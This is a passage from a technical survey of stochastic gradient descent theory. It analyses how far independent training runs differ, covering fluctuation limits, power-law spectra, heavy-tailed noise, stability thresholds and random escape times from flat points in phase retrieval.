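Here Θ(s, x) is the error at time s in the weight at position x. In the diffusive regime, where the ratio approaches a positive constant, this equation gains a Gaussian noise term of order 1, and runs keep differing however large d and T become. If the ratio grows without limit, the step size has to shrink to order 1/(σ√T) to keep the weights from diverging. The limit then contains only random motion, with no progress towards the true weights. Both cases require very large noise, because even at the boundary of the ballistic regime, σ is about √T times as large as the prediction errors due to the weights.

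The mean squared error over the weights and the prediction error, which weights the same errors by A, have deterministic limits in the ballistic regime and random limits in the other two. Balasubramanian and colleagues also determine how fast the deviations from these limits vanish in the ballistic regime. The deviations are of order 1/√T when σ is at most of order d and T grows more slowly than d², and of order σ/(d√T) when the target noise is stronger. In both cases the rescaled deviation of the mean squared error approaches 2∫Θ(s, x)U(s, x)dx, where U is the Gaussian limit of the rescaled deviations in the weights. If d is no larger than about √T, the error from sampling the function at only d points can hide the random part, and the theorem does not describe deviations on that scale.

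An extreme example shows that the agreement comes from the number of steps rather than the dimension. Let all entries of an input equal the same standard Gaussian number z, let all weights start with the same error m, and leave out target noise. Each step multiplies m by 1 − αz²/T. After one unit of time, the mean squared error m² has a relative spread of about 2α√(2/T), which is 8.9% for α = 1 and T = 1000. This spread does not depend on the number of weights, and a hundred times as many steps would divide it by ten.

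One of Balasubramanian and colleagues' examples has covariance 1 + cos(2π(i − j)/d) between entries i and j. Its runs agree because each step removes only a small fraction of the prediction error on the current training example. That fraction is the step size times ‖x‖², which is about 2α/T here and goes to zero, whereas in the uncorrelated model it stays near γ. Averaging over many independent directions cannot explain the agreement, because this covariance has only three non-zero eigenvalues for any d above 2.

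Runs can therefore agree either because small steps remove the noise, or because many directions average out its random part while its average effect still raises the curve. If each step removed a fixed fraction of the prediction error and the data had only three directions, runs would differ at any d. When d and the number of steps T increase in proportion, 1/√T and 1/√d shrink together, so the narrowing alone doesn't show why runs agree. Comparing the common curve with the gradient-flow curve is a better test, because the common curve lies above it in the second case.

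### Recent theorems for fixed dimension

When the dimension is fixed, runs agree only because the steps are small. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyzes the path from the start of training with batches of b examples, as the step size η goes to zero. Over any fixed interval of time, measured as steps times η, the weights deviate from the noiseless path by about √(η/b), so a batch four times as large halves the spread in the weights. The rescaled deviations follow a linear stochastic differential equation.

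In *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, Keslin and Wu (2026) study the period after the loss has settled. They prove that the error in the weights, divided by the square root of the step size, stays close to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is a Gaussian process with a steady pull towards zero. Their bound covers the largest gap between the two over a whole time window, so it also applies to quantities such as the chance that a run crosses a given level at any time in that window.

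For least squares, the stationary covariance of this process is a multiple of the identity. The excess loss at the floor and its standard deviation then both shrink in proportion to the step size, so the relative spread does not depend on step size. With uncorrelated inputs, the relative spread is √(2/d), as in the earlier formula. With unequal eigenvalues, d is replaced by the effective dimension, which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For the covariance with three eigenvalues, the effective dimension is about 2.7 and the relative spread is 87%. Small steps thus make runs agree closely on the way down, but close relative agreement at the floor requires a large effective dimension.

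Keslin and Wu also analyse a bias that arises when the loss is not quadratic, and so is absent in least squares. The average weights settle away from the minimum by an amount proportional to the step size. The leading part of this bias cancels if we run SGD on the same examples with step sizes γ and 2γ, then subtract the second result from twice the first.

There is no floor when the step size decreases. In *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Flamand and Brunel (2026) use a step size of c/n at iteration n, with c large enough. The distance to the minimum is then of order 1/√n, and the rescaled path again approaches a Gaussian process. Their theorem needs strong convexity only near the minimum, and it covers estimators such as the geometric median.

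### Recent theorems for growing dimension

*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) gives a general method for deriving deterministic limits for a few summary statistics and random limits for their fluctuations. Gheissari and Jagannath apply it to the projection-based models described earlier, with Gaussian data. Near a fixed point of the deterministic equations, √d times the deviation of the statistics follows a linear stochastic equation. The equation for u is a least-squares counterpart that also holds away from the fixed point.

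The noise term printed in their theorem is incomplete for squared lengths because it leaves out the random length of each step. For least squares with target noise, it would include only the first term of q and overstate the spread at the floor by a factor of √3 at γ = 1.

Their proof that fluctuations can depend on the data distribution uses a correction to the central limit theorem. Projections of non-Gaussian data with a non-zero third moment are only approximately Gaussian, which can change the expected motion by order 1/√d. This change is too small to affect the deterministic limit, but near a fixed point, multiplying by √d makes it order 1. This particular effect does not arise in least squares, because features of the input distribution other than its mean and covariance affect the expected changes only at order 1/d.

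*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) considers a single-layer network with a non-linear output, trained from a random start. It finds that the overlap between the learned and true weights, multiplied by the square root of the dimension, stays random in the limit. In the same run, the length of the part of the learned weights perpendicular to the true weights follows a deterministic curve.

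Two further results concern linear statistics a·w, such as the prediction for one new input, rather than the loss. Agrawalla, Balasubramanian and Ghosal (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online Least-squares SGD*, prove that a·w is approximately Gaussian around its true value when the number of steps exceeds d^(1+δ) for some δ > 0 and the step sizes decrease suitably. This is slightly more steps than in the setting of Ψ, where the number of steps is proportional to d. Their earlier paper, *Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online SGD in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023), allows far larger dimensions, almost exponential in the number of steps t, but with a step size of η/(dt). The step sizes then sum to only η/d, so the average weights hardly leave their starting point, and the Gaussian approximation is centred on that average rather than on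 the true value.

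## When the spread does not shrink in linear models

The 1/√d law rests on several properties of the earlier proofs. Each example moves the loss only slightly, its random effect has a finite variance, the expected changes pull runs back towards the common curve, and training stops at a fixed scaled time. Linear models can lose any of these, and the spread then shrinks more slowly, stays constant or becomes infinite. (Non-linear models add random escape times from flat points.)

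### Few effective directions

Suppose the eigenvalues of the input covariance K are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/d². For large d, they sum to π²/6 and their squares sum to π⁴/90, so the effective dimension approaches (π⁴/36)/(π⁴/90) = 2.5. It is already 2.47 at d = 100. The squared length of a Gaussian vector with this covariance therefore has a relative spread of √(2/2.5), or 89%. Adding more weights does not reduce this spread.

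The effect on SGD depends on the step size. With steps of γ/d, the one-pass comparison theorem still applies because the largest eigenvalue is 1. But the average eigenvalue goes to zero as d grows, so the noise term disappears and the common curve is that of gradient flow. At the noise floor, the excess loss is about 0.82γ/d of the total loss. Runs differ in this excess by 89%, so a band around the excess loss on a logarithmic axis never narrows at the floor. A band around the total loss still narrows to zero because the excess is such a small part of it.

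Steps of γ/d are also smaller than they need to be for such data, since SGD remains stable with a step size s that does not shrink with d. With such a step size, a single example changes the loss by an amount that does not depend on d, so the bound of C/d² on the variance of one surprise fails. At s = 0.1 with noisy targets, the excess makes up about 9% of the loss at the floor, and the total loss varies between runs by about 8%, whether the model has a hundred weights or a million.

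The rank-one noise that homogenized SGD leaves out matters here too. Without it, the stability limit would be s = 2/tr(K), or 1.22. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* keeps the corresponding term. For Gaussian inputs, a largest eigenvalue of 1 and one example per step, the expected loss stays bounded if s is below 1 and

½ Σᵢ sλᵢ/(1 − sλᵢ) < 1

With eigenvalues 1/i², this requires s < 0.61, half the simpler limit.

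One very large eigenvalue causes more trouble. Let K have one eigenvalue equal to d and all others equal to 1, as happens roughly when every pixel of an image rises and falls with the overall brightness. The average eigenvalue is about 2, which suggests that SGD with step size γ/d is stable for γ below 1. If the error lies along the first eigenvector, one example multiplies the loss by about

(1 − γz²)²

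where z is a standard Gaussian number. At γ = 0.5 this factor has mean 0.75, but after a single step the loss already has a relative spread of 189% at any d. An example with z = 3 multiplies the loss by about 12. The exact condition above puts the stability limit at γ = 2 − √2, or 0.59.

Many datasets have eigenvalues roughly proportional to i^(−p) for some exponent p. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) gives several reasons. In signals and images with 1/f noise, for example, power rises as a power law towards low frequencies, and the eigenvalues of a large covariance matrix follow the same profile. The neural tangent kernel, which describes how a very wide network responds to small changes in its weights, also has polynomially decaying eigenvalues for common networks. The table gives the effective dimension for several exponents and the relative spread of the corresponding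 Gaussian quadratic form at the largest size.

| p | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 | Relative spread at d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 4,030 | 278,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 35 | 516 | 5,800 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 16 | 58 | 126 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 59% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 89% |

The effective dimension grows without limit only if p is at most 1, so averaging over many directions can explain agreement between runs only in that range. At p = 1, which *4+3 Phases* calls the "high-dimensional line", the effective dimension grows like (log d)². For larger p, the sum of the eigenvalues converges, so the number of input features can be infinite and the step size can stay constant, whereas for smaller p the sum diverges and the step size has to shrink as the number of features grows.

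The paper's simulations follow its Volterra equation on both sides of the line, with models of 200 to 12,800 weights. This is weaker evidence about spread than it looks, because the equation describes the expected loss for a given set of random features, averaged over the examples. The paper only conjectures that this expected loss stays close to the deterministic curve, and proving this would not show how far single runs lie from their average. A spread of 8% is also hard to see on logarithmic axes that cover several orders of magnitude.

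For linear regression on a fixed dataset, Paquette and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They scale K to have trace 1 and require its largest eigenvalue to be at most M/√d for a constant M. The squared eigenvalues then sum to at most M/√d, so the effective dimension is at least √d/M. Eigenvalues proportional to 1/i² violate the assumption because the first one accounts for 61% of the trace. Power-law eigenvalues, proportional to 1/i^p, satisfy it only when p is at most ½. The effective dimension still grows with d when p is between ½ and 1, so the assumption seems stricter than concentration requires.

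A "power-law spectrum" can also mean that the eigenvalues have a power-law density between 0 and 1, as in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) and *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*. For example, the sequence (1/d)², (2/d)², …, 1 has an effective dimension of about 5d/9. Adding weights then adds directions of every size, not just smaller and smaller ones. In the second paper, SGD closely matches the predicted curves at d = 1,000 for a range of exponents, using 30 runs. Those results do not carry over to eigenvalues of 1/i².

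A complicated covariance spectrum does not by itself make runs differ. *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) derives a deterministic limit for classifiers trained on Gaussian clusters with general covariances. These include power-law covariances, for which a fixed number of summary statistics is not enough.

### Heavy-tailed noise

In this case, the inputs are again uncorrelated and Gaussian and the step size is γ/d, but the noise ε in the targets is heavy-tailed. The probability that |ε| exceeds a large value u falls like u^(−a), where a is the tail index. An example with large noise raises the loss by about γ²ε²/(2d), and one unit of scaled time contains d examples.

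If a is above 4, then ε² has a finite variance and the total of these increases varies by about 1/√d, as before. If a is between 2 and 4, the variance of ε² is infinite, and so is the variance of a surprise, which the proof needs to be at most C/d². The largest of d independent values of ε² is of order d^(2/a). The generalized central limit theorem, which covers sums with infinite variance, shows that the whole sum fluctuates by the same order. After division by d, the spread is of order

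d^(2/a − 1)

At a = 3, the spread scales as d^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many weights instead of four. At a = 2.5, it takes 32 times as many. The spread has to be measured with percentiles because the standard deviation across runs is infinite.

The limiting curve Ψ is the same for any a above 2, since it depends on the noise only through σ². The proof in *Convex Quadratics IV* uses eighth moments of the prediction error, far more than the limit requires. There is no such limit when a is 2 or below, because the noise in the usual examples has no finite variance, which makes the population risk infinite for every choice of weights. When a is below 2, the noise contribution to the squared distance from the true weights also grows with d.

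Heavy tails are easy to miss when d is moderate. In one example, a = 3, γ = 1 and the size of the noise follows a Pareto distribution, which is an exact power law above some minimum. With d = 400, the largest single increase at the floor in one unit of scaled time is typically about 6% of the excess loss. The spread between runs under Gaussian noise is 7%, so the two bands look similar. With d = 1,000,000, the largest increase is still 0.4%, about three times the Gaussian spread of 0.14%.

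Large jumps also remain fairly common. In the same example at d = 400, a single target at least doubles the excess loss in about 1% of runs per unit of scaled time, and this probability falls only like 1/√d. The loss still converges to Ψ in probability, but without the guarantee from the theorems for light-tailed data that failures become rarer than any power of 1/d.

*Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* cites a theorem of Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché that the largest eigenvalues of large random matrices with heavy-tailed entries stay random and have power-law tails themselves. Training curves depend on these eigenvalues, so when inputs are heavy-tailed, two datasets from the same source could give different curves in multi-pass training, however large the datasets are.

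SGD can also produce heavy-tailed weights from light-tailed data. With step size s, each update multiplies the error in the weights by the random matrix I − sxxᵀ and then adds a random vector from the target noise. Most multiplications shrink the error, but a chance sequence of large inputs can enlarge it many times over. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gurbuzbalaban, Simsekli and Zhu, 2020) shows that this multiplicative noise is the main source of heavy tails in linear regression. If the matrix were the same at every step, light-tailed target noise would give light-tailed weights.

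Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020) find in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* that light tails are possible only if the inputs cannot take arbitrary values and the step size is small enough. Gaussian inputs therefore always produce power-law tails in the long run. The exponent depends on the step size, the batch size and the spread of the data.

For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, we can calculate when these tails matter. Let R be the factor by which one example, without target noise, multiplies the length of the error. The tail index of that length is the positive number α that solves

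E[R^α] = 1

The excess loss is proportional to the squared length, so its mean is finite if α is above 2 and its variance if α is above 4. At moderate γ, α is of order d, and we could not see the tail in any feasible number of runs. At d = 50, α falls to 4 only at γ = 1.914. But α can be small at ordinary step sizes when there are few effective directions.

Heavy-tailed weights are therefore not evidence of heavy-tailed gradients. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) makes this point and notes that the step size changes the tail index of the weights when multiplication creates the tail, but does not change the tail index of the gradient noise. An experiment could use this difference to distinguish the two cases.

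*Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) looked for such tails in a small two-layer network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. Schmid and Murray trained 256 copies starting from the same weights and estimated the tail index of the losses across copies. Their equations for the mean and covariance of the weights predicted the total variance to within 10% at low and intermediate levels of batch noise. The predictions became less accurate as the estimated tail index fell, which is consistent with a few extreme runs increasingly determining the variance.

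### Steps near the stability limit

For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, the limiting curve is stable for γ below 2, but the average loss diverges once γ reaches 2d/(d + 2), which is 1.92 at d = 50. The limit drops a correction of order 1/d, which is usually tiny compared with the pull towards the floor, whose strength is γ(2 − γ). Near γ = 2 that pull almost vanishes, so the correction determines whether the loss grows.

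The correction affects the spread well before the average diverges. The fluctuation equation predicts a relative spread of √(2/d) at the floor for every γ, which is 20% at d = 50. The exact recursions for the mean and mean square of ‖v‖² give the following values for the excess loss.

| γ at d = 50 | Mean excess loss divided by its limit | Relative spread at the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.04 | 20% |
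| 1.5 | 1.14 | 23% |
| 1.8 | 1.56 | 33% |
| 1.9 | 4.17 | 83% |

At γ = 1.9 the limiting curve is still stable, but its value is less than a quarter of the true average. A larger model brings both columns closer to the theory, because the average diverges at about γ = 2 − 4/d, which rises towards 2 as d grows. The limit theorem holds for any fixed γ below 2, but the dimension required for an accurate approximation grows as γ approaches 2.

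The average loss can diverge even when most runs do not. Without target noise, each step multiplies the loss by an independent factor R². The average loss grows if the mean of R² is above 1. The loss in a typical run grows only if the mean of log R² is above 0, because the sum of the logarithms determines its size. The logarithm gives much less weight to rare large factors, so the second condition needs a larger step size. The step sizes above which the average loss and the typical loss grow are called the mean-square threshold and the Lyapunov threshold, respectively.

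When a single weight is trained on standard Gaussian inputs without target noise, the average loss can grow while the loss of a typical run shrinks. Each step multiplies the loss by (1 − sz²)², where s is the step size and z is the input. The average loss diverges for s above 2/3, while typical runs converge up to about s = 2.42. At s = 1, the average loss doubles at every step, and the loss of a typical run falls by about 57% per step. Nearly every run converges, and the average grows only because of runs so rare that an experiment would soon miss them.

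The gap almost closes when there are many equivalent directions. At d = 50, the variance of the loss diverges at γ = 1.914, its mean at 1.923 and typical runs at about 1.932. For large d, the thresholds for the mean and for typical runs differ by only about 24/d², so a simulation with hundreds of weights would hardly ever have a γ between them.

Schmid and Murray derive the mean-square threshold for the steepest direction of a general loss. If the curvature λ in that direction varies between examples with relative variance κ, and each step averages B examples, the threshold is approximately

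s = 2 / (λ(1 + κ/B))

The formula leaves out a small correction that vanishes when every example has zero gradient at the minimum. For the single Gaussian weight, κ = 2, and B = 1 gives 2/3 again. Full-batch gradient descent has the threshold 2/λ. To leading order, the threshold for typical runs is as far above 2/λ as the mean-square threshold is below it. With λ = 1 and B = 20, the mean-square threshold is about 1.8 and the threshold for typical runs is about 2.2.

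This symmetry holds for one direction when κ/B is small. It fails in the model with 50 uncorrelated inputs, where both thresholds lie below γ = 2. In that model, an error in one direction makes the steps noisier in all the others, and this exchange limits γ to a much lower value than the curvature of any single direction would. Schmid and Murray leave open where between the two thresholds training settles in neural networks.

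If the targets are noisy and the step size is between the thresholds, the loss keeps fluctuating without diverging, although its long-run mean is infinite. The average over a growing set of runs then never converges, because each new extreme run can outweigh all the earlier ones, but the median remains well defined.

### Long runs

The one-pass theorem for least squares covers about d log d steps. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues prove a result covering the same number of steps for some non-linear models whose loss and statistics satisfy smoothness conditions. In scaled time this is of order log d, so doubling the guaranteed time requires squaring the dimension.

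With noisy targets and a moderate γ, the spread at the floor stays near √(2/d) long after the guarantee no longer applies. But no theorem of this kind can cover all times at a fixed d. Gaussian inputs and noise can be arbitrarily large, so if a run continues forever, its loss will eventually exceed any given value.

Without target noise, the relative spread really does grow with time. The logarithm of the loss has a variance of about 2γ²(2 − γ)²t/d, as the fluctuation calculation showed. If the logarithm is roughly Gaussian, the mean of the loss exceeds its median by a factor of

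exp(γ²(2 − γ)²t/d)

At γ = 1, this factor reaches e, about 2.7, when t = d. Exact averages of R² and log R² at d = 50 give 2.6, so the formula is still accurate at that point. As t grows further, a shrinking share of runs accounts for most of the mean. At t = 4d, the mean is about 55 times the median, and only about 8% of runs lie above the mean.

This hardly matters in practice for a model with many equivalent directions. At γ = 1, the loss falls by a factor of about e^d by t = d, which is more than 10²¹ when d = 50. Target noise or rounding error would normally stop the decline much earlier.

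With few effective directions, the mean loss across runs becomes much larger than the median while the loss is still at ordinary values. In the earlier example of a single Gaussian weight, now with a step size of s = 0.1, well inside both stability thresholds, the median loss after 50 steps is about 4 millionths of its initial value. The mean is about 90 millionths, some 23 times as large. Roughly 3% of the runs account for half of that mean. About three out of four samples of ten runs would include none of these runs, and their average would usually be far below the true mean.

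## Non-linear models and runs that start near a flat point

The limits described so far apply to linear models, whose loss is a quadratic function of the weights. Many non-linear models have similar limits, because their risk depends on the weights only through a few inner products. Single runs follow these limits closely if learning begins at once. If runs start near a point where the risk is flat, learning begins at a random time in each run, and the differences between runs do not shrink as the dimension grows.

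### Overlap equations

A generalized linear model applies a fixed non-linear function to x·w. Logistic regression, for example, turns x·w into the probability of a class. A multi-index model uses a fixed number of such products, as a two-layer network with a few hidden units does. Suppose the targets come from a model of the same kind with true weights w\*, and the inputs are uncorrelated standard Gaussians. Then p = x·w and p\* = x·w\* are correlated Gaussians whose joint distribution depends only on ‖w‖², w·w\* and ‖w\*‖². These inner products are called the overlaps, or order parameters. The risk is an average over p, p\* and the label noise, so it depends only on the overlaps.

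Let ℓ′ be the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to p. An SGD step then moves the weights by −(γ/d)ℓ′x. Write Q = ‖w‖² and m = w·w\*. Averaging over the new example, as for least squares, and letting d grow gives

Q′ = −2γ E[ℓ′p] + γ² E[ℓ′²]

m′ = −γ E[ℓ′p\*]

The averages on the right depend only on Q, m and the fixed length of w\*, so the equations are closed. The γ² term comes from the random direction of each step and lengthens the weights. It does not appear in the equation for m, because random moves are as likely to reduce the overlap as to increase it. For least squares, ℓ′ is the prediction error, and combining the two equations gives the earlier equation for Ψ.

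With correlated inputs, there is one such pair of equations for each eigenvector of K, as for least squares. (The equation for Q in the 2023 preprint of Collins-Woodfin and colleagues counts the term with w\* once instead of twice.)

The theorem covers one-pass SGD with Gaussian inputs, a step size of γ/d, and initial and true weights whose lengths stay bounded as d grows. It also requires that the slope of the loss grow at most polynomially and that the risk be a sufficiently smooth function of the overlaps. Over any fixed interval of scaled time, the overlaps of a single run stay within d^(−ε) of the solution for some ε > 0, except with a probability that falls faster than any power of 1/d. This bound holds only until the weights exceed a chosen length or the overlaps leave the region where the risk is smooth. If the risk is smooth everywhere and the loss grows no faster than quadratically,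 the weights cannot blow up in finite time, so the bound holds over the whole interval.

The result also covers non-quadratic statistics that are smooth functions of the overlaps. In a simulation of logistic regression, Collins-Woodfin and colleagues plot the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted class probabilities are from the true ones. The 80% band over ten runs narrows around the predicted curve as d increases.

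The average eigenvalue λ̄ again limits the step size γ. If the loss is convex in p with curvature at most L, and the labels have no noise, the distance to the true weights is guaranteed to fall throughout training for γ up to 1/(Lλ̄). For least squares, L is 1, so this limit is 1/λ̄, half the exact threshold of 2/λ̄. For two-class logistic regression, L is ¼, so the limit is four times as large.

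### Noise can choose the solution

Paquette and colleagues left open whether SGD noise helps in non-convex problems. The overlap equations give an example in which it changes the solution. In a model that Collins-Woodfin and colleagues call phase chase, SGD trains two weight vectors w₁ and w₂ to minimise the average of ((x·w₁)² − (x·w₂)²)². Any pair with w₁ = w₂ or w₁ = −w₂ is a solution. If both vectors start with squared length Q, and c is their inner product, uncorrelated inputs give

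Q′ = −16γ(1 − 12γQ)(Q² − c²)

c′ = −192γ²(Q² − c²)c

Dividing one equation by the other shows that c(1 − 12γQ) stays constant during training. Under gradient flow, c stays constant. Starting from Q = 1 and c = 0.5, gradient flow therefore ends with vectors of squared length 0.5, while SGD with γ = 0.02 ends at about 0.42. SGD favours shorter vectors, as a penalty on large weights would. This bias comes from the random choice of examples, but it is the same in every large run.

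### Extensions from 2024 to 2026

In a diagonal linear network, the prediction is linear in x, but each coefficient is a product uᵢvᵢ of two trained weights. A few overlaps don't give a closed system of equations here. With uncorrelated inputs and true coefficients βᵢ, the rate at which gradient flow reduces the average of (uᵢvᵢ − βᵢ)² depends on the average of (uᵢ² + vᵢ²)(uᵢvᵢ − βᵢ)², whose rate of change depends on another average, and so on without end. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* closes the system with products of four resolvents, one each for u, v, the true coefficients and K. The deterministic limit is a partial differential equation with integral terms instead of a finite system.

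The proof requires K to be diagonal, since otherwise the resolvents do not commute, and assumes that the weights stay bounded. For a special case with K equal to the identity and a small enough step size, the paper proves that the weights stay bounded and that the risk of homogenized SGD falls to zero exponentially with high probability. In simulations with non-diagonal K, runs still agree more closely as d increases, but the approximating diffusion seems to require the rank-one noise that homogenized SGD omits for least squares.

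The theorem also covers the trace of the Hessian divided by d, which measures the average curvature of the risk. In one simulation with large steps, the risk rises steeply while this curvature falls. At large d, such a spike is part of the curve common to all runs, though it looks like bad luck in a single run.

Adaptive methods choose the step size from the gradients seen so far, so the step size is random too. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Adaptive Stepsize Algorithms and Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, 2026) presents joint work from 2024 showing that the risk and the step size both approach deterministic curves. AdaGrad-Norm, for instance, sets the step size to a constant divided by the square root of the running sum of squared gradient lengths. Each training example adds only a small part of that sum, so random variation averages out of the step size as it does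 out of the loss.

On least squares with noisy targets, the sum grows in proportion to time, and the step size falls like t^(−1/2) for any covariance. Without target noise, the step size settles at a positive constant if the eigenvalues stay away from zero. If their density near zero follows a power law, the step size may fall to zero. García Malaxechebarría also considers an idealized line search, which picks the step size that lowers the risk fastest at each moment. This line search can be arbitrarily slower than the best fixed step size, because the greatest immediate decrease may come from directions that matter little later.

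### Phase retrieval from a random start

In phase retrieval, the targets are noisy values of (x·w\*)², so w\* and −w\* fit equally well. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *Escaping mediocrity*, study one-pass SGD on this problem with the loss ½(y − (x·w)²)² and label noise of variance Δ. They rescale the weights to a fixed length after every step, so the only overlap left to track is m, the cosine of the angle between w and w\*. The excess risk is 2(1 − m²), which does not depend on the sign of m. It is highest at m = 0, where its slope is zero.

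Arnaboldi and colleagues measure time as τ = γ × steps/d, which is γ times the scaled time used so far. Their limiting equation is

dm/dτ = m [4(1 − 6γ)(1 − m²) − 2γΔ]

The factor m comes from rescaling the weights to a fixed length after each step. An average step shortens the weights without changing their overlap with w\*, so rescaling increases the overlap in proportion. The random part of the steps lengthens the weights, which slows this growth. Without label noise, the two effects cancel at γ = 1/6, and SGD learns nothing at larger step sizes.

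A random start has an overlap of m = g/√d, where g is approximately a standard Gaussian number. While m is small, it grows like e^(λτ), with

λ = 4 − 2γ(12 + Δ)

(Here λ is a growth rate, not an eigenvalue.) Let the escape time be the moment when the excess risk has fallen to half its initial value. Without label noise, the ratio m²/(1 − m²) grows at rate 2λ until the end of training, and for large d this gives

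escape time = (½ ln d − ln|g|) / λ

Changing the risk threshold adds a constant to the escape time. The dimension d and the random start contribute separate terms, so increasing d delays all runs equally. The quartiles of |g| are 0.319 and 1.150, and the logarithm of their ratio is 1.28, so the middle half of the escape times spans 1.28/λ at every d. At γ = 0.05 without label noise, λ is 2.8 and the span is 0.46.

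| Dimension d | A quarter of runs have escaped by | Half by | Three quarters by | Span of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.64 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 2.01 | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.83 | 3.02 | 3.29 | 0.46 |

The span does shrink relative to the median escape time, from 33% to 15% in the table, but only like 1/log d. As d grows, predictions of the number of examples needed to escape therefore become more accurate in percentage terms, but a plot of the runs around their escape looks just as scattered.

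### The loss during the drop

Without label noise, each run's excess risk, as a fraction of its initial value, follows

1 / (1 + e^(2λ(τ − escape time)))

All runs follow the same curve, shifted in time. At the median escape time, the middle half of the runs have between 26% and 82% of their initial excess risk left, and the middle 80% have between 14% and 97%. These figures do not depend on d.

The average curve over runs has a different shape from any single run's curve. At γ = 0.05, a single run's excess risk takes 0.78 units of τ to fall from 90% to 10% of its initial value, and the average takes 1.24. Late in training, each run's excess risk falls at rate 2λ, but the average falls only at rate λ, because a few runs that started with a tiny overlap still have most of their initial risk. Fitting a decay rate to this part of the average curve would therefore give half the rate of the individual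 runs.

If we shift each run so that its escape falls at time zero, the curves coincide again, up to the usual differences of order 1/√d. Once all the runs have escaped, their risks are nearly the same even without shifting, although about half of the runs have reached w\* and the rest −w\*. The overlap is a linear statistic of the weights, so it ends near +1 in some runs and near −1 in the others.

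All of this is consistent with the theorem of Collins-Woodfin and colleagues. Over a fixed time interval, the overlap of a large run stays near zero, because the escape takes a time of order log d. Their extension to order d log d steps can also end before the escape. They analyse a version of phase retrieval with |x·w| in place of (x·w)², in which the length of the weights is free. The run first approaches a saddle, where the length has settled but the overlap is still near zero, and then the overlap grows exponentially. A warm start, which uses a spectral method to find initial weights with an overlap of order 1, avoids both the delay and the random escape time.

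A start near a saddle does not always have this effect. Diagonal linear networks have a saddle at zero weights, but if every weight starts at the same small value, the distance from the saddle is not random. For any fixed starting value, large runs leave the saddle at about the same time.

### A deterministic equation or a random process

Arnaboldi and colleagues conclude that randomness in the steps has little effect on the escape. They solve the deterministic equation from a random initial overlap and find that it predicts the average escape time of simulated SGD well. Averaging g² before computing the escape time gives a value about 0.64/λ earlier (0.23 at γ = 0.05) than averaging the escape times themselves. This gap comes from starts with unusually small overlaps. They also compare SGD runs from one shared start at d = 3000 with a stochastic equation. It reproduces the variation between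 runs, which the deterministic equation cannot, but the typical escape time changes little.

Ben Arous and colleagues and Rangriz reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. From a random start, the overlap magnified by √d stays random in the limit. For phase retrieval with weights of fixed length, the process for μ = √d m is

dμ = λμ dτ + √(4γ(12 + Δ)) dB

where B is a Brownian motion. Its noise is as large as μ itself at the start, so it is not obvious how a deterministic equation could work at all.

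The solution of this equation shows why both results hold:

μ(τ) = e^(λτ) (g + N(τ))

Here N(τ) is a Gaussian random variable that sums the noise up to time τ, with noise at time s weighted by e^(−λs). Later noise adds little because it has less time to grow. By τ = 1/λ, N has 86% of its final variance, and from then on the run nearly follows the deterministic equation, as if it had started from (g + N)/√d instead of g/√d. Since g + N is Gaussian with mean zero, like g, the middle half of the escape times still spans 1.28/λ. The noise only makes the typical overlap larger, which moves the whole distribution of escape times earlier.

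The final variance of N is

γ(12 + Δ) / (2 − γ(12 + Δ))

compared with 1 for g. At γ = 0.05 without label noise it is 0.43, which moves the escape times in the table earlier by only 0.06. This fits Arnaboldi and colleagues' conclusion about typical escape times. The noise does affect individual runs, however. If all runs share a start with g = 1 and differ only in their examples, the middle half of the escape times still spans about 0.33, and this does not shrink with d either. Fixing the initial weights therefore removes less than a third of the spread in this case. With a much smaller γ it would remove nearly all of it.

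Arnaboldi and colleagues find that γ = 1/(12 + Δ) minimises the number of examples needed to escape. At that step size N has variance 1, so the examples seen early in training matter exactly as much as the initial weights. With d = 3000 and no label noise, half of the runs escape within about 73,000 steps, and the middle half of the escape times spans about 23,000 steps.

Under the deterministic equation, a run that starts exactly at m = 0 never escapes. The random process does escape because N replaces g, and its escape times again span 1.28/λ.

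In other problems the noise can matter far more than the start. Ben Arous and colleagues study the recovery of a direction v from noisy matrices θvvᵀ + W, where the entries of W are independent standard Gaussians and θ is the signal strength. From a random start in n dimensions with step size 1/n, the overlap with v, magnified by √n, approximately follows

dμ = 4(θ − 1)μ dt + 2√2 dB

For θ above 1, μ grows, and they expect SGD to find the direction in about n log n steps. At θ = 1.2, which they use in simulations, the growth rate is 0.8. The accumulated noise has variance 5, and the initial overlap has variance 1. A deterministic equation that uses only the initial overlap would predict the typical escape about 1.1 time units too late, out of roughly 4.6 at n = 1500. Below θ = 1, the process pulls μ back towards zero, and SGD needs far more examples to find any signal.

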